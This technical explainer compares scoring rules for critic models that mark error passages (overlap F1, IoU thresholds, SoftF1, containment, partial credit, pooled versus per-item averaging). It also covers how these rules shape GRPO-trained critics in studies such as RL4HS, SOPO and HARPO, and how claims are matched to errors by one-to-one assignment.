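A step index is one number, but a marked passage has a start and an end, so a critic can find the right error and still mark too little text, too much text, or a stretch that begins a few characters late. Exact matches are also rarer, because an output of 100 characters contains 5,050 possible passages. Scoring rules for passages therefore differ mainly in how much credit they give a claim that covers only part of the error or runs past it.

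### One error under seven rules

Suppose an output has 100 characters and one reference error, at characters 41 to 50. With P and G again standing for the characters that critic and reference mark, seven rules are in use:

- identical boundaries: 1 if P and G start and end at the same characters, and 0 otherwise
- overlap F1: 2 × |P ∩ G| / (|P| + |G|), a shorter way to write the harmonic mean of precision and recall
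- IoU: |P ∩ G| / |P ∪ G|
- IoU threshold: 1 if the IoU is above a fixed value t, and 0 otherwise
- any shared character: 1 if P and G have at least one character in common, and 0 otherwise
- partial credit: precision and recall for each matched pair of passages, averaged over all passages before taking the harmonic mean
- containment: 1 if the whole claim lies inside the reference error, and 0 otherwise

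With one claim and one error, partial credit equals overlap F1, so the two share a column here:

| Claim | Identical boundaries | Overlap F1, partial credit | IoU | IoU above 0.2 | Any shared character | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43–48 (inside the error) | 0 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 46–55 (shifted by half) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 31–60 (three times too wide) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
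| 1–100 (the whole output) | 0 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 51–60 (adjacent miss) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If these five claims formed one GRPO group, their advantages would be:

| Rule | 43–48 | 46–55 | 31–60 | 1–100 | 51–60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap F1 | 1.38 | 0.43 | 0.43 | −0.77 | −1.46 |
| IoU | 1.56 | 0.29 | 0.29 | −0.83 | −1.31 |
| IoU above 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 | −1.22 | −1.22 |
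| Any shared character | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −2.00 |
| Containment | 2.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

Requiring identical boundaries gives no training signal, because every claim scores 0. With an IoU threshold, training encourages the shifted and wide claims as strongly as the one inside the error, and tightening the boundaries of a claim that already passes doesn't raise its score. If any shared character counts as a match, training encourages even marking the whole output.

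### Different mistakes with the same score

The claim 46–55 misses half of the 10-character error, while the claim 31–60 covers all of it but is three times as long as the error. Both have an F1 of 0.50, because F1 depends only on the number of shared characters and the combined length of the claim and the error: 2 × 5/(10 + 10) equals 2 × 10/(30 + 10). IoU also scores the two claims equally, since it rises and falls with F1.

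The difference can matter to whoever uses the claim. A person checking the marked text would see the whole error in the wide claim. A program that deletes the marked text would remove 20 correct characters along with it. Precision and recall do separate the two claims (0.50 and 0.50 for the shifted one, 0.33 and 1.00 for the wide one), and a developer can keep some of that information by weighting them unequally:

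weighted F-score = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

With β = 0.5, which gives precision more weight, the shifted claim still scores 0.50 and the wide claim falls to 0.38. Setting β = 2 gives recall more weight and raises the wide claim's score to 0.71.

F1 also gives the adjacent miss at 51–60 the same score as a miss at 91–100. Distance-based credit on step numbers would score the closer claim higher, but overlap scores are zero whenever the passages don't overlap. If every critique in a group misses, GRPO receives no signal from that group, even if one critique's marked passage ended a single character before the error began.

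Lyu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Error Span Detection*, describe this flat region as a defect of the F1 used for translation errors. Their replacement, SoftF1, counts the characters on which the two annotations differ and compares that number with the length of the text. Leaving out their weights for severity, let D be the number of characters that only one side marks and L the length of the output:

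- soft precision = 1 − D/(L + |P|)
- soft recall = 1 − D/(L + |G|)

SoftF1 is the harmonic mean of the two. In the example, the shifted claim and the wide one no longer tie, scoring 0.91 and 0.83. But SoftF1 depends on the size of a miss and not its distance from the error, so marking 51–60 and marking 91–100 both score 0.82. A critic that marks nothing scores 0.90, which is more than a critic scores for marking 31–60, even though 31–60 covers the whole error. SoftF1 is therefore a risky training reward, since a critic could get most of the reward by marking nothing.

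Lyu and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B write 256 annotations of each translation, then used SoftF1 to select the one most similar, on average, to the rest. Compared with selecting the annotation with the highest model probability, this raised the average SoftF1 from 0.919 to 0.932 but lowered F1 from 0.531 to 0.513. SoftF1 scores would fall in such a narrow range if even an empty annotation scored close to 1 on most texts.

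Many researchers still use character F1. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) uses it to measure agreement between human annotators, and *Automatic Labelling of Speech Translation Errors* (2026) uses it to score models. Both papers give half credit when the two sides mark the same character with different severities. A claim with perfect boundaries but the wrong severity therefore scores 0.50, which adds a third kind of mistake to the two that F1 already cannot distinguish.

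### Where to set an IoU threshold

A threshold on the overlap score determines whether two passages match, and its value sets how much boundary error is allowed. *JuICE* (2026), a benchmark of cultural and linguistic errors in long answers, makes a rare attempt to choose this value from data. It contains 7,470 marked errors in 1,050 answers, each confirmed by native speakers of the language or culture concerned. A critic's claim counts as correct if its word-level IoU with some reference error exceeds the threshold t.

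To choose t, the researchers paired critics' claims with reference errors. They used the model gemma-4-31B-it to decide, from the passages and written reasons in each pair, whether both pointed to the same underlying problem. For each critic they evaluated, they then found the value of t at which the IoU rule agreed best with the model's decisions. The median of these values was 0.2. At that threshold, the F1 between the two sets of decisions averaged 0.79.

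This is fair agreement, but as a training reward the IoU rule would still make many wrong decisions. If the two kinds of disagreement are equally common, about a fifth of the pairs that the rule accepts concern different errors, and it rejects about a fifth of the pairs that concern the same error. No threshold would remove all of these mistakes, because two people can mark the same words and object to different things in them. The judging model can also be wrong, and it was one of the critics being evaluated.

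A threshold of 0.2 is lenient. A claim of the same length as the error has to share just over a third of its text with the error, and a claim that contains the whole error can be almost five times as long and still match. This low value fitted best, which suggests that critics and annotators often find the same problem but mark very different boundaries around it.

In *JuICE*, raising the threshold t lowered critics' scores but changed their ranking very little, and most models kept their places. The threshold would matter more in training. At t = 0.5, only the claim 43–48 in the example would pass, and its advantage would be 2.00 instead of 0.82. A threshold fitted to untrained critics may also become unsuitable once training changes how much text they mark.

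The choice of overlap measure matters as much as the threshold. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses the overlap coefficient, which divides the number of shared characters by the length of the shorter passage, and requires at least 0.8. In one of its examples, a person marked 60 characters and a model marked 40, with 34 in common. The coefficient is 34/40, or 0.85, so the two match, although their IoU is 0.52. In the 100-character example, this rule accepts a claim that marks the whole output (coefficient 1) and rejects the shifted claim (0.5). The rule may suit comparing annotators who mark at different levels of detail, but as a reward it would have the same weakness as accepting any shared character.

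### Any shared character or partial credit

Perrella, Morales Agostinho and Zaragoza (2026), in *Span-Level Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, tested matching rules by lengthening the passages that four language models had marked as errors in translations. They added more and more characters on both sides of each passage. The longer passages are less precise, so a sound rule should give them lower scores.

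Adding a few characters to the marked passages reduced F1 almost to zero when a match required identical boundaries. When overlapping passages earned partial credit, F1 fell gradually as characters were added. When any shared character counted as a match, F1 rose, because a longer passage is more likely to touch an error. Perrella and colleagues conclude that this last rule favours critics that mark long passages, whether or not anyone intends to exploit it.

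They also object to pooling characters, the method that the yearly Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has used in recent competitions. Suppose an output has two errors, a wrong number of 5 characters and a garbled phrase of 45, and each of two critics finds one of them exactly:

| Critic marks | F1 on pooled characters | F1 with partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Only the phrase | 0.95 | 0.67 |
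| Only the number | 0.18 | 0.67 |

Pooling characters across passages weights each error by its length, so a wrong phrase nine times as long as a wrong number counts nine times as much. In the annotation schemes used for translation, each marked passage is one error, and annotators record its severity separately from its length. A wrong dose in a medical text may be only two characters long. Partial credit gives every error equal weight by first computing precision and recall for each pair of passages. This requires matching claims to errors, and Perrella and colleagues use the one-to-one assignment that gives the highest F1.

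In the paper's comparison of thirteen systems on data from the 2025 WMT competition, the choice of matching rule changed the results considerably. One system ranked first when boundaries had to be identical, seventh when any shared character counted as a match, sixth with partial credit, and twelfth under the competition's own measure, which pools characters. The paper recommends partial credit, with results pooled over the dataset.

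Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompts*, considered that recommendation and kept the looser rule. They wanted to know whether a critic had identified the right error, and they argue that partial credit can undervalue this when critics and experts mark text at different levels of detail. Their data were 600 English–Russian translations, each annotated by three professional linguists, with two serving as references and the third as a human comparison. They scored the same answers with any shared character, with partial credit, and with GPT-5.4 deciding which marked passages described the same error:

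| Who marked the errors | F1, any shared character | F1, partial credit | F1, matched by GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third human expert | 45.5 | about 40.2 | 53.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.3 | 36.8 | 54.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.9 | 39.6 | 51.7 |

Both models score higher than the human expert when any shared character counts as a match, but lower when overlap earns partial credit. When GPT-5.4 does the matching, the expert scores between the two models. The figure of 40.2 is calculated from the published drops in the expert's precision and recall.

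The models mark more text around an error than the experts do. When Popov and colleagues scored three models with partial credit, the models' precision fell by 14 to 20 points, while their recall fell by only about 2. The expert's precision and recall each fell by about 5 points. A developer who needs tight boundaries should count the extra text against the models, but one who only needs to know that the error was found could reasonably ignore it.

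Partial credit is the safer of the two rules to use as a reward. Both score a claim on the right error above a miss, but only partial credit gives a critic a reason to mark less text. *Thakaa at AlexandriaX-2026* (2026), which describes a system for finding errors in Arabic translations, gives a small example. Widening the passages the system marked raised its score by 0.0090 under the competition's measure, half of which is character F1, but by only 0.0019 under partial credit with pooled results. The wider passages covered more of the reference errors but made each matched pair less precise.

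### Claims inside the reference error

Annotators often mark a whole phrase when only part of it is wrong, as in the RAGTruth example about ultrasound dates. Belikova and Rykov propose a measure for such cases, Span Coverage F1, which gives full credit to any claim that lies inside the reference error:

- coverage precision = claims that lie wholly inside a reference error / all claims
- coverage recall = reference errors that contain at least one whole claim / all reference errors

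Span Coverage F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. It treats the reference as a region that contains the error, not as the error's exact extent. In the ultrasound example, marking only the wrong numbers would score 1, while a claim that runs one character past the annotators' phrase would score 0.

This changes what a critic should do when it has found the error but doesn't know how much text the annotators marked. Suppose the reference is equally likely to be 41–50 or 31–60. The average scores are:

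| Claim | Identical boundaries | Overlap F1 | IoU above 0.2 | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41–50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| 36–55 | 0 | 0.73 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 31–60 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.50 |

Under F1, the critic scores slightly higher by following one of the two conventions than by marking a passage of intermediate length. Under containment, it should always mark the shorter passage.

Belikova and Rykov compared Span Coverage F1 with five other measures, again scoring one held-out annotator's marks against those of the others. Two of the five, DetEval-1D and CLEval-1D, were adapted from measures of text detection in images. DetEval-1D matches a single claim to a single error only if the claim covers at least 80% of the error and at least 40% of the claim falls within the error. None of the five claims in the 100-character example would qualify. CLEval-1D is based mainly on the number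 of characters covered.

In one version of the test, the reference contained every character that at least one of the other annotators had marked. Belikova and Rykov separated the cases in which the held-out annotator's marks lay inside this reference from those in which the two only partly overlapped. They also tested an artificial critic that marks a single character inside each reference error:

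| Measure | Marks inside the reference | Partial overlap | One character per error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical boundaries | 0.032 | 0.028 | 0.014 |
| Character F1 | 0.605 | 0.664 | 0.057 |
| Character IoU | 0.503 | 0.551 | 0.031 |
| DetEval-1D | 0.281 | 0.406 | 0.014 |
| CLEval-1D | 0.605 | 0.650 | 0.057 |
| Span Coverage F1 | 1.000 | 0.347 | 1.000 |

The artificial critic marks only 3.1% of the reference characters on average but has a perfect Span Coverage F1. Shortening a claim can never lower this score, so training a critic on it alone would encourage marking single words or characters. Belikova and Rykov advise reporting it alongside a measure such as character F1. A reward that averaged the two would give the artificial critic about 0.53, which is still high for a critic that marks so little of the reference text.

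A developer with several annotators must also decide how to combine their marks. No method is obviously right, and the effect on the score depends on the matching rule. When Belikova and Rykov switched from a reference containing only the characters most annotators had marked to a broader one, Span Coverage F1 rose from 0.410 to 0.750, while DetEval-1D fell from 0.574 to 0.239. Character F1 was the least sensitive of the three, falling from 0.653 to 0.568.

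### Averaging per item or pooling the dataset

A developer can score a critic on a whole dataset by computing F1 for each output and averaging the results (macro-averaging), or by adding up the counts over all outputs and computing F1 once (micro-averaging, or pooling). With partial credit, pooling averages precision and recall over all marked passages in the dataset. The two methods differ most when many outputs have no errors, because they score empty annotations differently.

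Perrella and colleagues set precision to 1 if the critic marks nothing and recall to 1 if the reference marks nothing. An output then has an F1 of 1 if neither marks anything and 0 if only one does. This convention is sensible for a single output, but it can give a high average score to a critic that marks nothing. In the English–Spanish part of the 2024 WMT data, 77.4% of the translations have no marked errors. A critic that never marked anything would have an average F1 of 0.77 per translation there and a pooled F1 of 0.

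Perrella and colleagues tested this weakness by randomly deleting some of the errors that critics had marked. The deletions added no information, yet the critics' average F1 per translation rose as more marks were deleted, while their pooled F1 fell. Deleting marks only from translations where the critic had made exactly one raised the per-translation average even further. On the 2025 data, a system that had found about 6% of the errors ranked first of thirteen when they averaged partial credit per translation and last when they pooled it.

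The empty case creates a second flat region, because when an output is correct, a critic that marks one stray character has an F1 of 0, as does one that marks the entire text. Lyu and colleagues object that a critic with one small false alarm is closer to the truth than one with many serious ones. If every critique in a GRPO group marks something in a correct output, all of them score 0, so the scores don't train the critic to mark less.

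Pooling avoids both problems in evaluation, but pooled F1 can't serve as an ordinary reward because it is computed over a whole dataset, and GRPO needs a score for each critique. A critic trained on overlap F1 is therefore trained on the per-item version, which favors marking no errors.

A critic that expects an F1 of 0.5 on faulty outputs should mark a passage only if it estimates that the probability of an error is above 67%, based on the earlier threshold of 1/(1 + m).

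Pooled F1 calls for much less certainty. Suppose the critic considers marking another passage of c characters that has probability p of lying entirely within an error. On average, marking it adds 2pc to the numerator and c to the denominator of the pooled formula, 2 × |P ∩ G| / (|P| + |G|). This raises the score if 2p is larger than the current F1. For a critic with a pooled F1 of 0.5, any passage with a probability above 25% is worth marking. A critic can therefore mark too few passages for the benchmark while still doing what its reward encourages.

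A developer who wants high pooled F1 could instead reward each critique with 2 × |P ∩ G| − F × |P|, where F is the critic's current pooled F1. With F = 0.5, marking nothing in the 100-character example scores 0, marking 43–48 scores 9, and the adjacent miss scores −5. On a correct output, marking one stray character scores −0.5 and marking all 100 scores −50, so the penalty again grows with the size of the false alarm. The shifted and wide claims still tie at 5, and the developer would need to update F as the critic improves.

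## What models trained on an overlap reward learn

A critic trained on overlap F1 learns to mark text more accurately, but also to leave more outputs unmarked. Both effects appear in RL4HS, a training method that Su and colleagues from Apple and National Taiwan University presented at the ICLR 2026 conference.

In one study, researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as a critic on RAGTruth, whose responses are summaries, answers to questions, and descriptions of businesses written from structured data. The critic reads the source and the response, reasons in steps, and ends with a list of unsupported passages, which can be empty. With one attempt per response, reasoning before answering did not improve results. When the researchers took the best of many attempts, results were much better with reasoning than without it. This suggested that reinforcement learning could help, because the model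 could already produce good answers occasionally.

The reward was overlap F1, with a value of 1 if neither the critic nor the annotators marked anything. GRPO compared 16 attempts at each response. Error-free responses outnumber faulty ones in two of the three tasks, so Su and colleagues weighted the data to make both kinds count equally. These are the averages over the three tasks:

| 7B critic | F1 | Precision | Recall |
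|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 16.2 | 26.2 | 12.3 |
| Supervised training | 50.1 | 54.1 | 47.0 |
| GRPO | 54.2 | 64.9 | 47.3 |
| CAPO (GRPO with less weight on error-free responses) | 55.9 | 62.9 | 51.2 |

The critic trained with GRPO had much higher precision than the supervised one and almost the same recall. The two critics were trained separately, and only the GRPO one reasons before it answers, so the table does not show how GRPO changes an already trained critic. In the curves from the GRPO run, precision stayed fairly high while recall gradually fell. Su and colleagues kept the checkpoint that did best on validation data, so the final figures probably understate how far recall would have fallen with longer training.

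In one of their cases, a model-written description of a restaurant in Santa Barbara mentions "catering services", which the source data do not list. The untrained critic accepted the claim, while the trained one marked exactly those two words. Its reasoning was less exact, since it called the words inconsistent with the data and then speculated about a typing error. The reward does not depend on this reasoning, so a clear explanation would not have increased it.

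### Why marking nothing pays

An empty answer can easily score a full 1, since the response only has to be error-free. If the answer marks anything, it scores 1 only when it matches the annotators' marks character for character, which rarely happens.

Suppose a critic cannot yet tell faulty responses from error-free ones and marks something in half of its attempts. On a faulty response, half of the attempts that mark something overlap the error with an F1 of 0.6, and the rest miss it. The average advantages are:

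| Response | Critic's answer | Average reward | Reward minus group mean | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-free | Nothing marked | 1 | +0.50 | +1.00 |
| Error-free | Something marked | 0 | −0.50 | −1.00 |
| Faulty | Nothing marked | 0 | −0.15 | −0.58 |
| Faulty | Something marked | 0.30 | +0.15 | +0.58 |

If error-free and faulty responses are equally common, marking nothing has an average advantage of +0.21 and marking something has an average advantage of −0.21. Training therefore pushes this critic towards empty answers, even though giving them teaches it nothing about errors. On an error-free response, the reward depends only on whether the critic marks anything. On a faulty response, answers that mark something vary in quality, which increases the standard deviation by which GRPO divides.

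Su and colleagues measured the same bias in the untrained model, whose empty answers received higher average advantages than its other answers. They attribute the bias to GRPO's normalisation. In the example, dividing by the standard deviation widens the gap between the two kinds of answer from 0.35 to 0.42, but most of the gap is already in the raw rewards.

### Why a smaller reward for empty answers fails

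Lowering the reward for a correct empty answer, for example from 1 to 0.5, has no effect under GRPO, because all the attempts in a group concern the same response and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the change. On an error-free response, the rewards become 0.5 and 0, but the advantages stay at +1 and −1.

Su and colleagues therefore applied the reduction after the normalisation. Their variant, Class-Aware Policy Optimization (CAPO), multiplies all advantages on error-free responses by 0.5, a value they chose using validation data. In the example, an empty answer gets an advantage of +0.50 on an error-free response and −0.58 on a faulty one, so the preference for empty answers disappears. This works much like training on half as many error-free responses.

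CAPO raised average recall from 47.3 to 51.2 but lowered precision by two points. The gain was largest on the business descriptions, where F1 rose from 56.3 to 60.4. F1 fell slightly on summaries, from 51.2 to 50.9.

Another remedy is to drop the division by the standard deviation, so that the size of a reward matters again. Su and colleagues tried this with three values of γ, the reward for a correct empty answer:

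| Unnormalised variant | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.1 | 52.5 | 53.6 | 52.3 |
| γ = 0.5 | 54.7 | 62.2 | 49.4 |
| γ = 1.0 | 53.1 | 64.1 | 45.8 |

They write that a higher γ increases recall, but their figures show the opposite, and the incentives agree with the figures. If m is the F1 the critic can expect on a faulty response, the earlier reporting threshold of 1/(1 + m) for p, the probability of an error, becomes:

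p > γ/(γ + m)

For m = 0.5, the critic should mark something only if p is above 0.17, 0.50 or 0.67 for the three values of γ. The critic must be more certain when the reward for an empty answer is higher.

Su and colleagues conclude that normalisation is crucial and that rescaling cannot fix the problem, but their results support a weaker conclusion. Rescaling changed recall once the normalisation was removed, and the variant with γ = 0.5 scored slightly above ordinary GRPO (54.7 against 54.2), though below CAPO. With γ = 1.0, recall was lower than under ordinary GRPO, so removing the normalisation did not remove the bias. The table gives no margins of error, and differences of about a point could be chance.

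### The same drift in a 4B critic

*SOPO* (Dong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) started every reinforcement learning run from the same supervised critic, so its performance can be compared before and after. The critic was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoning model, trained on 5,090 RAGTruth responses in the supervised stage and 10,000 in reinforcement learning, which used the same reward as Su and colleagues.

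| 4B critic | F1 | Precision | Recall | Faulty responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | 58.7 | 57.5 | 59.9 | 86.0% |
| Then GRPO | 60.2 | 66.4 | 55.1 | 80.5% |
| Then CAPO | 60.4 | 62.2 | 58.7 | 84.8% |
| Then SOPO (GRPO with hints from a teacher) | 63.3 | 67.3 | 59.8 | 81.9% |

The first three columns pool characters over the whole test set, so they can't be compared directly with the task averages for the 7B critic. The last column is the share of faulty responses in which the critic marked anything.

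GRPO lowered recall by 4.8 points, partly because the critic returned more empty answers. Based on the published precision and recall for whole responses, the critic marked something in about 970 of the 2,700 test responses before GRPO and about 860 afterwards. The share of faulty responses it flagged fell by 11 points for summaries, 8 for answers to questions and 3 for business descriptions. The drop was generally larger where errors were less common. In the training split that Su and colleagues used, about a third of the summaries and answers contain an error, compared with 69% of the business descriptions. Marking nothing earns a higher average reward when fewer responses contain errors.

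At this size, CAPO restored most of the lost recall but gave up about half of the gain in precision, so F1 hardly changed. When Dong and colleagues ran each critic on the test set ten times, F1 averaged 59.8 for CAPO and 59.5 for GRPO.

Dong and colleagues also argue against CAPO's scaling of advantages after normalisation. They say it can make training unstable because a group's advantages may no longer average to zero. This is a problem when the scaling factor varies within a group. But in CAPO, every attempt in a group concerns the same response and gets the same factor, so the average remains zero. The instability they observed came from a version of their own method that scaled each attempt by its number of dialogue turns.

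The method lets the critic try again during training. If an attempt has an F1 below 0.6, a larger teacher model may point out the first faulty step in the critic's reasoning and ask a guiding question. The teacher has the reference errors but must not reveal them. The critic can make up to six attempts, and its reward is the average F1 across attempts, reduced by 20% of that average for each extra attempt. The reduction discourages the critic from failing on purpose to get a hint. On the test set, the critic gets no help from the teacher.

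With hints, the average F1 over ten test runs was 63.3, which was 3.9 points higher than with GRPO (95% interval 1.3 to 6.6). The interval does not cover differences between training runs, because Dong and colleagues did not repeat the training. The hints brought recall back to its supervised level, but the critic still flagged fewer faulty responses than the supervised critic. It must therefore have regained recall largely by marking more of the unsupported text in the responses it flagged. The effect on recall also depended on the model, and for an 8B critic recall was lower with hints (56.5) than with GRPO (58.0).

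The form of the hint also mattered. A guiding question alone gave an F1 of 62.3, while an analysis of the mistake alone gave 59.5, slightly below GRPO without hints. Letting the teacher reveal parts of the answer gave 61.7. Rewards rose faster at first in that version, but the critic did worse on new responses.

### Short passages and groups with equal scores

Dong and colleagues give two reasons why overlap F1 is a hard reward to learn from. The first is that a small boundary mistake lowers the score far more on a short passage than on a long one. Suppose the unsupported text is the number "24" and the critic marks "24 weeks". It has found the error, but the six extra characters reduce its F1 to 0.40. On a 40-character error, six extra characters would only reduce it to 0.93.

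The length of an error can determine whether training encourages or discourages the same boundary mistake. Suppose a group has three answers: one marks the error exactly, one includes six extra characters, and one misses the error. If the error is 40 characters long, the answer with six extra characters has an advantage of +0.63. If the error is two characters long, that answer's advantage is −0.16, so training discourages it even though it found the error. Annotators often disagree about boundaries, so part of this penalty reflects how they tend to mark them.

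The breakdown by passage length is only weak evidence that hints solve the problem. For passages between the 0.5th and 1st percentiles of length, average F1 was 0.309 with GRPO and 0.557 with full hints. If the percentiles refer to faulty responses, about five fall in that band. Hints made little difference on the shortest passages, which are mostly wrong numbers and dates.

More surprisingly, responses with exactly one unsupported passage were often the hardest, with an average F1 of 0.559 for GRPO and 0.584 with full hints. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the critic's tendency to mark correct text in a response that is otherwise sound. The F1 formula may also lower scores on these responses, even when the critic is no worse at finding their errors. Suppose a critic has a 50% chance of finding each passage, independently, and makes no false marks. Its average F1 is 0.50 when there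 is one passage and 0.58 when there are two of equal length, because finding one of the two gives an F1 of 0.67.

Some responses are also so hard that all eight attempts score zero, and the model learns nothing from them under GRPO. Larger groups would contain a success more often but waste more computation on easy responses, where every attempt is right. In the 4B experiments, the training program skipped groups that gave no signal. Only 41.3% of the attempts generated for GRPO contributed to an update, compared with 48.0% when a teacher gave hints. The hints helped because a second attempt could succeed where the first had failed, which gave the group unequal scores.

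### What happens when the reward changes

Both projects trained on overlap F1 throughout, so they cannot show whether another formula would cause less drift or instability. *HARPO* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares an overlap reward with one that ignores location, using two versions of Qwen3-4B trained on RAGTruth's summaries and answers to questions. One version earned credit only for its verdict, while the other earned 1 for a valid format, plus the overlap F1 if the verdict was right. As long as the verdict agrees with the model's marks, a wrong verdict already has an F1 of zero, so this reward equals Su and colleagues' reward plus a constant, which GRPO subtracts.

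| 4B critic | F1 of marked text | Precision of verdicts | Recall of verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict reward only | 44.4 | 82.7 | 72.7 |
| With overlap F1 | 50.4 | 85.9 | 71.6 |

The overlap reward made the critic better at locating errors, as intended. The largest gain was on business descriptions, which neither version of the critic had seen in training. The critic trained with the overlap reward also flagged about 5% fewer responses. A decrease is expected from the reporting threshold, but this one is much smaller than the one Dong and colleagues found.

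*VIEScore2* (Du, Ku and colleagues, 2026) varied the overlap formula for a critic that marks defects in generated images on a 16 × 16 grid. The critic's GRPO reward includes a weighted F-score over the marked cells. Du and colleagues compared values of β, the weight on recall, and kept β = 1 because it gave the highest IoU on development images. That supports ordinary F1 as a starting point. But no value of β removes the advantage of empty answers, since an empty grid always earns 1 on a clean image and 0 on a defective one. Du and colleagues limited empty references by capping clean images with location labels at 10% of the training set.

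An IoU threshold can have a much larger effect, judging by *OPERA* (2026), which trained a model to find objects in videos. With a threshold of 0.3, the average training reward reached about 0.75, but the final segmentation score was only 26.7 because the model drew oversized boxes. With a threshold of 0.5, the score was 53.3. A box that contains the whole object can be up to 3.3 times the object's size and still reach an IoU of 0.3, but only twice its size at 0.5. Finding errors is a different task, but the same arithmetic applies to marked text.

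The evidence from translation concerns selection more than training. Lyu and colleagues used different formulas to choose among 256 sampled annotations of each translation. The annotations chosen by F1 contained about 46,400 marked passages, compared with 33,200 for SoftF1 and 24,500 for human annotators. The most probable annotations contained 37,600. F1 led to more marking, the opposite of the drift in RL4HS. A likely reason is that the formula compared each annotation with the model's other samples instead of a human reference. If most of those samples contain marked passages, an empty annotation scores badly.

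Lyu and colleagues then trained Llama-3.3-70B to prefer the annotations with the highest SoftF1 scores over those with the lowest. The model's character F1 rose from 0.475 to 0.538 when it gave a single answer. They did not train a comparison model on annotations ranked by F1, so the improvement may have little to do with the SoftF1 formula.

Research on code offers even less. *Reinforcement Learning for Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), a systematic review, found location measures in only one system, which used IoU and a ranking penalty as its reward. *From SFT to RL* (2026) has a language model grade the location as correct, partly correct or incorrect instead of measuring overlap. *HalluScope* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which studies errors in answers about images, tested two ways of combining an IoU score with a score for the number of passages, but both included IoU.

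None of these studies compared F1 with IoU as a critic's reward. IoU would probably make the drift towards empty answers worse, because it raises the reporting threshold. For a critic whose claims on faulty outputs have an F1 of 0.50, and so an IoU of 0.33, the threshold would rise from 67% to 75%.

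## Matching several claims to several errors

Overlap F1 pools all the marked characters in an output without matching individual claims to errors. A rule that counts errors needs such a matching, and the choice of matching method affects both the score and what the critic learns to report.

The loosest rule lets any number of claims match the same error. Precision is then the share of claims that match some reference error, and recall is the share of reference errors that some claim matches. Suppose an output has three reference errors, and a critic reports one of them correctly along with an error that does not exist. Precision is 1/2 and recall is 1/3, so F1 is 0.40. If the critic adds three rewordings of its correct claim, precision rises to 4/5 and F1 to 0.47, although the critic has found nothing new.

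One-to-one assignment removes this gain by using each claim and each reference error at most once. Only one of the four descriptions can match, the other three count as false alarms, and F1 falls to 0.25.

### How one-to-one assignment works

Suppose a critic makes two claims about an output with two reference errors, A and B. The score for each pair can come from character overlap, from the distance between step numbers or from a language model that compares the descriptions:

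| | Error A | Error B |
|---|---|---|
| Claim 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Claim 2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The scoring program then takes four steps:

1. Score every claim against every reference error, as in the table.
2. Drop the pairs below a threshold. At 0.5, claim 2 can no longer match error B.
3. Choose the pairing with the highest total score. The Hungarian algorithm, which dates from 1955, finds it without trying every possible pairing.
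4. Count the leftover claims as false alarms and the leftover errors as misses.

A greedy program would instead take the highest-scoring pair first. It would pair claim 1 with error A (0.9), leaving claim 2 with error B (0.1), for a total of 1.0. The best pairing puts claim 1 with error B and claim 2 with error A, for a total of 1.6. With the threshold at 0.5, the greedy pairing has one match, one false alarm and one miss, which gives an F1 of 0.50. The best pairing has two matches and an F1 of 1.

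Some greedy programs go through the claims in the order the critic lists them. Such a program would reach 1.6 here if claim 2 came first, so the critic's reward would depend on the order of its list.

Wullschleger, Kreis and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus Measures for Unstructured Biomedical Text Annotations*, briefly compared the two methods on sets of free-text annotations and found no significant difference. They used the Hungarian algorithm anyway, because it guarantees the best pairing. Its running time grows with the cube of the number of items, compared with the square for greedy matching, but the difference hardly matters for a list of ten claims. Scoring the pairs can take far longer, since ten claims and five errors require fifty comparisons.

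Dropping weak pairs before the assignment is safer than dropping them afterwards. Suppose claim 1 scores 0.6 against error A and 0.45 against error B, while claim 2 scores 0.45 against A and 0.1 against B. The assignment with the highest total score, 0.9, matches claim 1 to B and claim 2 to A. Both pairs score below a threshold of 0.5, so dropping them afterwards leaves the critic with no credit. If the program drops the weak pairs first, claim 1 still matches A.

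A program can also maximise the number of matches instead of the total score. Suppose the threshold is 0.3, claim 1 scores 0.9 on error A and 0.4 on error B, and claim 2 scores 0.4 on A and 0 on B. Matching claim 1 to A gives the highest total, 0.9, but leaves claim 2 unmatched. Matching claim 1 to B and claim 2 to A gives two matches with a total of 0.8, so this pairing is the right one to use if the reward counts matches.

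Two benchmarks for errors in AI-generated videos match claims to errors differently. *SPOTLIGHT* (Chinchure, Ravi and colleagues, 2025) maximises the total score of the matches. Each of its 1,604 reference errors has a start time, an end time and a written reason. In its strictest test, a claim can match an error only if at least 70% of the claimed time lies within the error and a language model rates the similarity of the two reasons at 0.7 or higher. *VeriPhy* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to judge whether a claim and a reference error describe the same defect wholly, partly or not at all, then looks for the largest number of whole and partial matches.

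### The price of an extra claim

With one-to-one assignment, let m be the number of matches, k the number of claims and n the number of reference errors. Precision is m/k and recall is m/n, which gives:

F1 = 2m/(k + n)

Suppose the critic is considering one more claim, which has probability p of matching an error that no other claim has matched. The expected F1 becomes 2(m + p)/(k + n + 1). This is higher than the current F1 if p(k + n) > m, which gives the same threshold as for pooled characters:

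p > m/(k + n) = F1/2

Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) derived the general form of this result in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*. If a classifier's probabilities are accurate, the best threshold for a positive label is half the highest F1 the classifier can reach.

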